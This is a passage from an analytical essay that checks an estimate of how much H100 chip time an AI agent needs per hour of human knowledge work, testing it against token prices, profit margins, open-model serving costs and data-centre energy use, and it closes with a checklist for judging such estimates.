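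The estimate of 0.5 H100-hours contains two errors that partly offset each other. It treats the full price of tokens as spending on computing, although part of it is the provider's profit, which makes the estimate too high. It also divides by the retail price of an H100-hour, which is far above what large cloud companies spend, and this makes the estimate too low. If half of the $6 token bill goes on chips at the $1.17 an hour that SemiAnalysis estimates for owners in 2026, the estimate rises to 2.6 H100-hours, about five times the published figure. The token bill itself may be too high. In one of the two studies caseymilkweed draws on, agents used 29 million input tokens and about 500,000 output tokens per eight-hour run, and proper caching could have made the runs much cheaper, according to the study.

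caseymilkweed then multiplies up to the whole world. At two workers per chip, the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2024 would do 8 million hours of work every hour, which the essay compares with a billion knowledge workers to get about 1%. But people don't work around the clock. A billion of them working 2,000 hours a year supply 228 million hours of work per hour on average, so the chips could add 3.5%.

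### Checking against prices

In the central case, an hour of work takes 200,000 fresh tokens. If about 9% of billed tokens are fresh, as for the analysts at SemiAnalysis, that corresponds to 2.2 million billed tokens. At the $0.99 per million that Nishball and colleagues estimate for Claude Opus 4.7, those tokens cost about $2.20. Epoch AI puts a software engineer's pay at $50 to $100 an hour, so the agent costs 2% to 4% as much. That agrees with the ratio of about 3% from successful runs on METR's tasks.

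The wage also limits how large T can be. At the same prices, an agent that needed more than 4.5 million fresh tokens per human-hour would cost over $50, so companies would have little reason to use it for routine work. The high case costs about $11, well below that limit.

Actual token budgets are consistent with a much higher T than the central estimate. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day. At $2.20 an hour, $300 would buy a day's work from 17 people. If an engineer used the whole allowance and got only one extra person's work from it, T would be 3.4 million.

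We can also check the chip time against prices, though profit margins are uncertain. Nishball and colleagues put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at over 70%, while Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, gives 40% to 50% as the widely reported figure for the industry. Computing therefore accounts for between $0.66 and $1.32 of the $2.20. That buys 0.6 to 1.1 H100-hours at $1.17 each, five to ten times the central case. This could be because Opus is much larger than the assumed model, or because Anthropic pays more for its chips and leaves many idle at quiet times.

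Using the cost of running an open model avoids having to estimate a profit margin. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* reports that running K3 on GB300 chips costs $0.07 to $0.11 per million tokens in tests that replay coding agents' sessions. For 2.2 million tokens, that is $0.15 to $0.24. This equals 0.17 to 0.26 H100-hours if a GB300 costs $2.31 per hour and counts as 2.5 H100s. SemiAnalysis cautions that for some set-ups it divides the cost among only some of the chips, so the true figure may be higher.

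K3 has almost the same number of active parameters as the central case, so this is the fairer test. It suggests that 0.11 H100-hours is too low by about a factor of two. Halving the utilization to 10% would raise the estimate to 0.22 H100-hours, in the middle of K3's range. So for an agent with a long history, 0.2 is a better single figure than 0.11, and an expensive closed model may need several times as much.

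### Checking against energy

Dean puts a data centre's peak power at 1,000 watts per H100. At 20% utilization, that gives

- 1,000 ÷ (0.2 × 10^15) = 5×10^-12 joules per useful FLOP;
- 5×10^-12 × 4×10^11 = 2 joules per fresh token;
- 2 × 200,000 = 400,000 joules, or 0.11 kilowatt-hours, per human-hour.

The number of agents a megawatt can run gives a separate estimate of the energy used per token. In Artificial Analysis's tests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a megawatt of H200 chips ran 2,600 agents, or 385 watts each. At that power, an agent that processes 970,000 fresh tokens an hour would use 1.4 joules per token. The same calculation for the GB300, after allowing for the rest of the data centre, gives about 0.1 joules per token.

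V4-Pro needs only about a quarter of the central case's FLOP per token in those tests. Scaling the energy up to match the central case gives nearly 6 joules on the older H200 and 0.4 on the newer GB300, and the central case's 2 joules lies between them. This is a rough check, because real agents pause while their tools run, and the true number of tokens per hour is probably lower than 970,000.

Even a rough energy check catches large mistakes. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for an hour of work costs about a cent. Someone who confused FLOP with FLOP/s could calculate that the same hour uses 400 kilowatt-hours and costs $40 in electricity, which is 18 times what customers pay for the tokens.

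### Questions to ask about an estimate

- Whose hour does it measure, and does that person already know the project or use AI?
- Do the number of parameters and the number of tokens come from the same model, at the same effort setting?
- Do the tokens supplied and the tokens needed both include input and reasoning, and does either count cached text again at every step?
- Does the total include failed attempts, subagents and checking?
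- Does the FLOP count include attention, and does the utilization match that choice and the chip's number format?
- Are the "workers" copies running around the clock or people working eight hours a day?
- How wide is the range for tokens per human-hour, and has anyone measured it on the kind of work in question?
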